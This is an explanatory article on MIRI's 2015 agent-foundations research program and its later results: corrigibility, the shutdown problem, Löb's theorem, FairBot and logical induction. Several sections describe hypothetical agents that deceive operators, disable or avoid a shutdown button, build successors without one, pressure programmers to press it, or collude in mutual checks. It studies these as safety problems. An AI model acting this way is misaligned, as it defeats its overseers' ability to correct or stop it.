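# MIRI's 2015 program on the foundations of agency for aligning superintelligence

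## The 2015 grant and the research agenda behind it

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, announced a $250,000 grant for a project called "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests". The principal investigator was Benja (also spelled Benya) Fallenstein, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The project was part of what MIRI came to call agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to reason, decide and pursue goals well, aimed at making advanced AI safe. "Superintelligence" here means, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's words, a system "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field".

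FLI picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million in total, according to Revathi Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). Elon Musk supplied about $6 million of that. The foundation Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after seeing that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to its *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

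MIRI planned to spend its $250,000 FLI grant over three years, on workshops and "a few person-years" of research, according to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* (2015). That is about $83,000 a year, or roughly a twentieth of MIRI's 2015 budget of $1.65 million (MIRI, 2016). Two smaller FLI awards also passed through MIRI's accounts. Including those, the total from FLI in 2015 was $166,943, about a tenth of the budget, according to MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016). Because FLI was one of many donors, it makes little sense to attribute particular theorems to its funding.

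On the grant page, the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, Fallenstein promised modest progress. The project would improve existing toy models of corrigible agents, which let their makers correct them or shut them down and have no incentive to resist or manipulate their makers. It would continue early work on foundations for embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. It would look for ways to overcome obstacles to cooperation among several agents. It would also take first steps on some problems that nobody had yet stated formally, such as ontology identification, which means finding the things a goal mentions inside a world-model built from other concepts. The approach followed the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 wrote down a toy model of a multistage rocket and an equation for rockets under ideal conditions, long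 before anyone could launch one into space.

The research agenda behind the grant was wider than the abstract, which does not name two of the agenda's main topics, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Yet *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein* (Kumar, 2016), FLI's later profile of the project, lists a theory of logical uncertainty as the project's largest result. FLI funded work on Vingean reflection separately, giving $36,750 to Ramana Kumar at Cambridge University, who was to work with Fallenstein on self-reference in a theorem prover.

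### The case for theory first

The grant took its title from *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a paper that MIRI released in December 2014. Nate Soares became MIRI's director the following year. The paper starts from the premise that more resources make almost any goal easier to reach. A superintelligent agent with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators, and resist anyone who tried to change it. Soares and Fallenstein derive three challenges from this: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals people give it, specifying goals worth pursuing, and making sure the agent helps its programmers fix it, since the early versions will certainly contain mistakes.

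Soares and Fallenstein want a formal understanding of a system as well as tests of it, and they use an oscillator to show why. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported that a genetic algorithm, set to design an oscillating circuit, had turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. A smarter search process will find stranger solutions, some of them only after it has left the test environment. The formal understanding would include a precise account of the problem the system is supposed to solve and an explanation of why that particular system solves it. The explanation has to wait until someone has a system, but work on the account of the problem can start now.

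Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described how an ideal player would choose a move, by building the tree of all possible continuations and working backwards from the ends. No computer can search the full tree, but anyone who understands it knows what a practical chess program is approximating and can explain why a given shortcut ought to work.

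The analogy shows how an impractical ideal can make practical methods intelligible, which is weaker than the conclusion Soares and Fallenstein drew from it. It does not show that reliable methods never arrive without such an ideal, and they concede that application has often come before theory. Their argument depends mainly on the stakes. They held that where mistakes can kill people, it is crucial "that the theory come first". A revised version, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), is more carefully worded and states that "certain theoretical insights" must come first.

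That revised version also gave the field its name. According to a July 2016 update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, MIRI was starting a second agenda, on machine learning systems, and wanted a title that showed the older agenda was one of several approaches.

### Four tests for a problem

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that are tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment, and unsafe to delegate to AI.

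A problem is tractable if people can make progress on it today, without a design for a smarter-than-human machine. In practice, this often meant looking for solutions that assumed the agent had unlimited computing power. *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* (Soares, 2015), a summary of the agenda on FLI's site, compares this to research on quantum algorithms before there were large quantum computers. The requirement that problems be uncrowded explains some surprising omissions. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification was absolutely crucial but left it out because plenty of people were already working on it.

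The topics pass the test of focus least clearly. Soares and Fallenstein admit that a good theory of decisions or of uncertainty would help anyone who wanted to build a powerful AI, safe or not, but they argue that it would help safety more. Crude methods of reasoning may well be enough to produce a superintelligence that works for reasons nobody fully understands, though they are unlikely to produce one that people can trust. If that is right, ordinary AI research has no pressing need for the missing theory and may never supply it.

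Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human systems to do much of the later work, but they worried about which parts to delegate. An AI has its own reasons to improve its eyesight, since better vision serves nearly any goal, but no such reason to repair a mistake in the goal itself. Nor can anyone safely ask a system that has incentives to deceive its programmers to design one without such incentives. This argument seems right for corrigibility and for the choice of goals. It does not obviously cover logical uncertainty, where a machine would gain from improvement just as it gains from better eyesight. For topics like that, Soares and Fallenstein argue instead that one has to understand a task before handing it over. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for faster approximations to it, while someone who doesn't can only ask for "good ways" to revise one's confidence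 and cannot check the answer.

### The problems, by example

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealized method for a machine to learn about a world it knows nothing about. The machine receives one bit per turn and has to predict the bits that follow. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be producing the bits. Shorter programs count for more (a program *n* bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ), and the machine's score depends on how well it predicts. The theory treats the machine and the world as separate, connected only by the stream of bits, but a real computer runs inside the world it is trying to predict. Solomonoff's ideal predictor is not computable, so none of the computable worlds it considers contains it. For an agent embedded in its world, Soares and Fallenstein ask which worlds the agent should consider instead, what makes one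 of them simpler than another, and how to score the agent.

Even a goal that is easy to describe, such as making as much diamond as possible, is hard to give to an agent. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known extension of Solomonoff's theory to agents that act, rewards the agent for what it observes. A very capable agent of this kind would sooner seize control of its own inputs than make diamonds, so the reward should depend on the world instead. But the agent's model of the world is a long program, and no part of it is labeled "diamond". The programmer can define diamond by its atomic structure, but somebody still has to find the atoms in the program. If the agent has meanwhile worked out quantum physics, its model may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to the atoms in the definition. Matching the terms of a goal to parts of the agent's model is called ontology identification, and the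 diamond example presents this problem without the philosophical difficulties about human values.

The example for decision theory is a prisoner's dilemma in which a deterministic program plays against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A program using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, since it can't physically affect that move. Defecting then gains a point either way, giving 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. So the program defects, the copy does too, and each gets 1. But two copies of one program make the same move, so the only possible scores were 2 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting.

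To reason like that in general, an agent needs logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if a fixed computation gave a different output from the one it actually gives. Exact copies are the easy case. Soares and Fallenstein report that no existing theory handles an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that makes the same move only 98 percent of the time. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had already written programs that cooperate by proving things about each other's code, an encouraging result that left the general question open.

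Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from facts one already knows. Imagine a box with one hole on top and two chutes below, containing a Rube Goldberg machine that sends a ball down one chute or the other. Ordinary probability theory works well for someone who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not for someone who has the complete blueprint and still can't tell where the ball will come out. The theory assumes that anyone who knows the facts also knows everything that follows from them. No real reasoner meets this assumption, and anyone who thinks through a plan or waits for a program to finish is in the same position as the person with the blueprint.

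Logicians study a simpler version of this problem, in which the reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences of Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about programs and proofs, so some sentence of PA is true exactly when the ball leaves by the top chute. Hutter and colleagues defined a set of starting probabilities with attractive properties, but by 2014 Will Sawin and Abram Demski had proved that no computable procedure can approximate it.

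The remaining topics are corrigibility and value learning. The main toy model of corrigibility is the shutdown problem, which is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when somebody presses a button, and tries neither to cause nor to prevent the press. Penalizing deception would not be enough, because it gives the agent a reason to look for manipulation that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The best proposal of the time, Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, was only a partial solution. A system might learn values from examples in which happy people are labeled good and suffering people bad. The simplest rule that fits those labels may be that human-shaped things should look happy, and an agent that learned this rule could start building animatronic dolls. MIRI treated value learning as a low priority in 2015.

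### Why an agent that relies on proof cannot trust its successor

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose specific actions one therefore cannot predict. It is named after Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict smarter-than-human minds. It matters because a less intelligent AI may well create the first superintelligence by rewriting itself or building a replacement. That AI could not predict everything its smarter successor would do, so it would need general reasons to trust the successor.

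Soares and Fallenstein studied this trust in formal logic, reasoning that people use formal proof when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that a careful AI might do the same before rewriting itself. Two theorems block the natural argument for such an AI, which is that its successor is sound because the AI itself is sound and the successor reasons the same way.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent proof system at least as strong as PA cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is less famous but more directly relevant. It states that if PA proves "if S is provable, then S is true", then PA already proves S. This is odd because it seems that a reasoner should at least believe that whatever it can prove is true.

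The proof uses a self-referring sentence, L, which PA can show to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable too, and so is "L is provable", because PA can verify any proof that exists. Together they yield a proof of S. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if L is provable, then S is provable". The theorem assumes that PA also proves "if S is provable, then S". Combining the two gives "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. PA therefore also proves that L is provable, and S follows.

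Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* derives Gödel's theorem from Löb's theorem in a few words. Saying that PA is consistent amounts to saying that 2+2=5 is not provable, which is equivalent to "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5". If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2+2=5.

Now take an agent that acts only when it has a proof in PA that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to switch on a smarter successor that follows the same rule. Its argument would run like this:

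1. *My successor takes an action only if it has a PA proof that the action is safe.* The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. *So if my successor takes some action b, then "b is safe" is provable in PA.* This follows from line 1.
3. *If "b is safe" is provable in PA, then b is safe.* Here the argument fails. The agent has to prove this line in PA, and by Löb's theorem it can do so only if PA already proves that b is safe.
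4. *So whatever my successor does is safe.* The agent needs line 3 for every possible b in order to get here. If PA did prove it for every b, then PA would prove every action safe, the catastrophic ones included.

The agent could still find a separate proof for each of the successor's possible actions, but that would require working out in advance what a smarter agent might do, which it could not do. The Löbian obstacle is that an agent relying on formal proof cannot in general prove that a successor using the same proof system is trustworthy.

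Strengthening the agent's mathematical system doesn't solve the problem. If an agent uses Peano arithmetic (PA) plus a new axiom that everything PA proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses plain PA. It still can't approve one that uses PA plus the new axiom, because Löb's theorem applies to the stronger system as well. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* states the general rule that a mathematical system can prove the soundness only of weaker systems, so a line of self-improving agents would have to give up some mathematics with each generation. If a system instead assumes that everything it proves is true, it becomes inconsistent and can prove any action "safe", as Ramana Kumar's abstract in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* points out. Agents can also trust their future versions too easily. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference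 in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe agents that put off an important task forever because each one is satisfied that a later one will do it.

The Swiss laboratory IDSIA, which won a grant in the same FLI round, took Löb's theorem as one reason to give up on formal proofs. It proposed systems that change themselves in small, reversible steps and keep the changes that experience shows to work. Soares and Fallenstein's oscillator example is a fair objection to relying on experience alone, since experience from before a system becomes very capable may be a poor guide to what it does afterwards. They also responded to the idea that using probabilities would remove the problem, writing that many of the same obstacles carry over "in a straightforward way" to early probabilistic logics. This left open whether every reasonable way of handling logical uncertainty would inherit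 the problem. The answer was still unknown in 2015, though logical induction suggested a year later that some approaches might avoid it.

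## Results on shutdown, cooperation and agents that model one another

Three of the agenda's problems had exact mathematical results by 2016 and gained new ones in 2025 and 2026. The problems are how to make an agent accept shutdown, how programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, and how agents can predict other agents that are predicting them.

### Shutdown

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A capable AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, so Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to the detonation.

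Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, built a small formal model around this idea. An agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. N is their first attempt at stating their goal, which may contain mistakes, and S rewards shutting down. They want to combine these into a single function U that meets five conditions:

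1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise it maximizes N.

Utility indifference combines the two functions like this, where *a* is the agent's first action and E stands for an expected value:

- If nobody presses the button, U = N.
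- If somebody presses it, U = S + f(*a*).
- The correction is f(*a*) = E[N, given no press and *a*] − E[S, given a press and *a*].

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it keeps running and 5 if it shuts down, the shutdown button has a one-half chance of being pressed, and disabling the button subtracts 1. Without the correction, leaving the button alone has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. Disabling it gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. The correction adds 10 − 5 = 5 if the button is pressed. Leaving the button alone then gives 10 whether or not anyone presses it, while disabling it still gives 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

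Suppose the button should also stop some heavy machinery, but a cable has come loose and fixing it would lower N by 0.1. A press would now leave the machinery running, which has a value of 0 under S. The correction grows to 10 − 0 = 10 and offsets the whole loss. Ignoring the fault is worth 10 and fixing it is worth 9.9, so the agent ignores it. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, the agent will not give up any value under N, however small, to keep its ability to shut down, however large the loss under S. It would also build successors without shutdown buttons if doing so gave slightly more value under N, which violates the fourth condition.

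A second failure arises because the agent chooses its first action as if it were certain that the button would stay unpressed. Suppose N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that could not reach its own button might instead commit to causing damage whenever it had bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button. Soares and colleagues thought a better treatment of counterfactuals might fix this failure. The first failure looked harder to them because compensating the agent for a shutdown is the central idea of the method.

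Jessica Taylor, also at MIRI, proposed limiting how hard an agent optimizes. Her "quantilizer" picks at random from, say, the best 1 percent of actions in some trusted distribution, such as what people usually do. Its expected harm is then at most 100 times that of an action drawn at random from the whole distribution.

#### Agents without a preference about when they stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, traces the difficulty to the assumption that an agent's preferences are complete. If such an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, any small improvement to either life breaks the tie, giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown if the long life improves or to seek it if the short life does.

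When preferences are incomplete, improving one option slightly need not create a preference between it and another. A person may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. Assigning each flavor a single number cannot represent these preferences. Thornley wants to train agents that have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths. Having no preference here means choosing at random. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility as if it could not affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. This would hold even if the agent's only goal were paperclips.

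One objection is that a trader can lead some agents with incomplete preferences through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but an engineer only needs to be able to build an agent that does it.

Under Thornley's proposal, the agent would not fix the loose cable. The repair carries a penalty of 0.1 however long the agent runs, and it only changes the chance of being stopped early, which the agent ignores. Thornley aims only to solve shutdown, not repair or the rest of corrigibility.

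Experiments provide some evidence that the training works. The October 2026 revision of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports on four language models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, trained with a reward that shrinks when a model keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. In one test question, a model writing a legal brief has a 65 percent chance of an early shutdown, for a score of 3, and a 35 percent chance of a later one, for a score of 9. It can raise the chance of the later shutdown to 75 percent, but doing so lowers the score by 2 points in either case. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent should decline. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the new training lowered the share of answers that accepted such offers by 5 to 20 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the models were choosing between written options rather than facing a real shutdown.

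Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutrality can make an agent pass up large gains. In one simple game, pressing a button adds three steps and lets the agent collect more coins, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer game offers. Thorstad also doubts that the theorems support fears of catastrophe, because an agent that cared at all about what people want would take an urgent shutdown request as a sign that continuing was dangerous.

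*Corrigibility* contains a possible reply to Thorstad. An agent told to maximize people's inner satisfaction might listen carefully to learn which drugs satisfy them most, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. So Thorstad's argument works for agents that already respect human wishes, but the shutdown problem matters most for agents that ended up with the wrong goals.

#### Other proposals and an impossibility result

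*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 conditions across a broad class of settings if the agent simply maximizes the discounted total of that reward. It proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses utilities in which some things matter infinitely more than others. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine tries to satisfy a human's preferences.

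*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to turn any goal into one that accepts updates. The method is meant to satisfy the first three conditions and the last, but it needs an extension to satisfy the fourth, which utility indifference failed to meet. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) instead proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down, so that an agent that escaped human control would switch itself off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent might threaten or harm people to get them to press the shutdown button. *Shutdown-seeking AI* argues that this problem is not so serious.

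### Programs that cooperate by proof

The programs that Mihály Bárász, Fallenstein and others wrote for the prisoner's dilemma include one called FairBot. It reads its opponent's source code and cooperates exactly when it finds a proof in PA that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a short proof:

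1. Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. Suppose that PA proves C. Then each FairBot eventually finds a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and C is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the programs' code, and PA can carry it out. So PA proves "if C is provable, then C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C. Both FairBots find the proof they need and cooperate.

Löb's theorem, which leads two FairBots to cooperate, also stops a cautious agent from trusting its successor. The cases differ because a proof that the FairBots cooperate causes them to do so, while proving that an action is safe has no effect on whether it is. An opponent cannot exploit FairBot by defecting against it, as long as Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves only true statements about the programs.

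FairBot may search forever if the proof it is looking for does not exist. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It applies to a FairBot that checks only proofs of up to *k* characters and defects if none of them works. Critch showed that two of these programs cooperate with each other once *k* is large enough. The proof that they cooperate can fit within *k* characters, even though the search is long, because it can be derived from the program's code without running the search, and writing down the number *k* takes only about log *k* symbols.

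#### The computer-checked version

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves this result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code.

Critch had assumed that a proof system can confirm any of its own proofs with a second proof of proportional length. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, an extension of PA, and proved a weaker polynomial bound of degree 16 for it. This weaker bound is enough because the argument uses it only on proofs much shorter than *k*.

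They also settled the open question of how the bounded FairBot plays against its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and its mirror image cooperates.

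Neither Duclaux and colleagues nor Levine identifies a gap in Critch's theorem. Levine mentions a "repaired" cooperation argument in an open problem but doesn't explain there what needed repair. The Lean proof adds no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, so the cooperation result is secure for the system it covers. The proof shows that a large enough *k* exists but does not calculate one, and Levine asks for an explicit value in the same open problem.

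Some matches remain undecided. In these, one program cooperates only because its search for a proof has failed, and its opponent has to prove that failure within the same length limit. Whether the opponent can do so depends on whether the system can prove, in about *n* symbols, that it has no contradiction of length *n*, which is an open question in logic.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider cooperation as a danger, since AI systems that are supposed to check one another might collude. They simulated populations of eight kinds of programs that had partial information about their opponents. In one set of runs, every population ended in mutual defection when the information removed 47 percent of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity, and in full cooperation when it removed 48 percent.

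### The five-and-ten problem

FairBot only has to prove what its opponent will do. An agent that compares its own options also has to work out what would happen if it chose differently, and using proofs to do this can badly mislead it.

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof of what it would get by taking each bill, then takes the one with the higher proven payoff. One sentence it might prove is "if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0". If the agent finds a proof of this sentence, it takes the five. The first half is then true, and so is the second, because the agent does not take the ten and formal logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The agent's proof system can therefore prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is then provable, so the agent takes the five unless it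 finds a better proof first.

Researchers have found patches that can block bad proofs, such as making the agent take any action it can prove it will not take. But these patches do not explain what makes a logical counterfactual correct.

Experts can make the same mistake. In 2022 Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They gave an example in which it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent, given a large enough limit on proof length. If the program finds a proof of the statement, it defects, so "I cooperate" is false and the whole statement is true. Löb's theorem then guarantees that the proof exists.

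Two decision theories associated with MIRI need logical counterfactuals to compare an agent's possible outputs. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the best overall policy before it knows what it will observe. In functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that the same procedure may be running in several places. Both theories recommend cooperating with an exact copy. But Yudkowsky and Soares had no general account of logical counterfactuals, so the theories describe how a good agent should choose without giving a complete method for doing it.

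### Agents that predict one another

An agent that learns by Bayes' rule starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its confidence toward the ones that predict well. Its predictions are guaranteed to become accurate if the truth is among those hypotheses. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth.

The condition is hard to meet when several such agents interact, because each agent's true environment then includes the others. If an agent considers every computable opponent, its best strategy is generally not computable, so its hypotheses leave out an opponent that reasons the same way. If that opponent is added, the best strategy against the larger set may again lie outside it.

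Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than *p*?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*.

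This freedom prevents paradoxes. For example, a program might query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would output 0, and if it always returned no, the program would output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. The proof that such an oracle exists uses a fixed-point theorem, much like John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium.

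In 2016 Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They constructed a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents that are uncertain which members of the set they face. Earlier solutions had worked only for small sets.

An agent that predicts well can still play badly, because in an unknown environment it may stop exploring too soon and never discover a better option. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore studied agents that pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by its probability, act on it for a while, and then pick again. They proved that these agents approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing strategy alone. No computer can run the oracle exactly, but an algorithm can approximate it with increasing accuracy.

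In a Nash equilibrium, two copies of a program still defect against each other in a single prisoner's dilemma. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have each agent predict its own actions along with everything else, using hypotheses that describe whole universes containing the agent. The agent's choices then become evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies can cooperate.

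The agents don't have to be told that they are similar, because the theory, like Solomonoff induction, gives more weight to shorter programs, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents. Using reflective oracles, Meulemans and colleagues construct agents whose hypotheses include every computable universe and still contain a grain of truth. They prove that such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each responds as well as it can to its own beliefs. The guarantee is limited because an agent can still be wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes.

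These agents follow evidential decision theory, choosing the action that would be the best news if they learned they had taken it. This avoids the need for logical counterfactuals, but the philosopher David Lewis called such reasoning "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues quoted that phrase when discussing the agent that builds an arm to press its button on tails. Cooperating with a copy is easier to defend, since both moves come from the same computation, while the arm has no influence on the coin. A theory of logical counterfactuals would have to distinguish such cases in general.

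## Logical induction, the main result of 2016

FairBot acts only on a finished proof, and a reflective oracle gives answers that no computer can work out exactly. An agent with limited time often has neither a proof nor an oracle, and must judge how likely a mathematical claim is before anyone has proved or refuted it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) is MIRI's main answer to this problem, known as logical uncertainty. It presents a computer program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and improves those probabilities over time.

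### Why ordinary probability fails

In probability theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", because in formal logic anything implies a true statement. A reasoner who followed the rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, without calculating anything. The same goes for every other arithmetical claim that has a proof.

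I. J. Good recognized this problem by 1950. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 were among those who proposed relaxing the rule until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. That leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, when the reasoner needs them.

Other researchers looked for good probabilities over all sentences at once. Hutter and colleagues described probabilities that keep a reasoner consistent in a weak sense, leave it open-minded about unproved claims, and make it certain of a general law as it checks more and more of the law's instances. Together, these properties rule out any computable approximation. Abram Demski's 2012 method is computable and becomes consistent in the limit, but that alone does not make its probabilities sensible before proofs are found.

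*Inductive Coherence* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant, Fallenstein and others, came closer. One of its conditions applies when a fast program can list sets of three claims, each set containing exactly one true claim. The probabilities within each set must then come to add up to 1, even before anyone knows which claim is true. But the paper's conditions only govern how probabilities relate to one another, so none of them requires a reasoner to give about 10 percent to the claim that some distant digit of pi is a 7.

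### The criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 percent. The market sets new prices every day, while a program called a deductive process outputs a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n*, the list might contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

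A trader is a program that produces a rule each day for how many shares to buy or sell. Its running time on day *n* can be at most some fixed polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³. The rule can use all prices up to and including that day's, but it must be continuous, so a tiny change in a price can make only a tiny change in the order.

Traders must respond continuously to prices because some sentences refer to their own prices. For example, a sentence could be true exactly when its price is below 50 cents. If the price is 49 cents, a share is worth $1 and traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents, a share is worth nothing and they should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If it has to switch gradually, there is some price at which it neither buys nor sells.

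Garrabrant and colleagues use "worlds" to value a trader's holdings before it is known which sentences are true. Each world labels every sentence true or false. A world is still possible on day *n* if it agrees with everything the deductive process has published by then and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". In each possible world, the trader's net worth is its cash, plus $1 for every share it holds in a true sentence, minus $1 for every such share it has sold.

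A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds possible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

*A market is a logical inductor over a deductive process if no trader computable in polynomial time exploits it relative to that process.*

The logical induction criterion weakens an older standard of rationality, which holds that nobody should accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A bookmaker who knows a proof that the bettor lacks can arrange such bets, so only someone who already knew all of logic could meet the older standard. The new criterion is attainable because it limits the bookmaker's computing time.

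A trader can profit even if nobody ever settles the sentences it buys. Suppose "A or B" can be proved but neither A nor B can. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5. Once the deductive process publishes "A or B", those shares are worth at least $10 in every world that remains possible.

### An example with digits of pi

Suppose the claim for day *n* is that a certain distant digit of pi is a 7, and that the digit's position grows so fast with *n* that no trader can compute the digit by day *n*. Suppose also that a tenth of these claims are true and that no fast method can pick out a group with a different proportion of true claims. If each new claim is priced at 30 cents, a trader can sell one share in each of 100 claims for $30 and pay out about $10. It gains about 20 cents a share and can repeat this forever.

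The trader has to sell one share, wait for the deductive process to settle that claim, and then sell another. If it sold a share every day, unsettled claims would pile up, because distant digits take so long to compute. In some possible world all of those claims would be true, so the trader's potential losses would have no limit and it would not count as exploiting the market. By waiting, it never has more than 70 cents at risk on an open claim, and its gains still grow without limit. No trader can exploit a logical inductor this way, so the price cannot stay at 30 cents. The same argument excludes any other price that stays above 10 cents, and a buyer that waits between purchases excludes any that stays below, so the price must approach 10 cents.

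This works only for distant digits. By day *n* a trader has enough time to compute the *n*th digit, so the price of "the *n*th digit of pi is a 7" has to approach $1 when the claim is true and $0 when it is false.

### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can produce such prices for any deductive process. It has three parts:

1. *Find prices that defeat a single trader.* Raise the price of whatever the trader would buy and lower the price of whatever it would sell. Because the trader's orders change continuously, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays put under this adjustment. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot gain in any world. A computer can search for prices so close to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*, or $1 over all time.
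2. *Give traders budgets.* Shrink a trader's orders so that it can never lose more than *b* dollars in any possible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses anyway, so a large enough budget never affects it.
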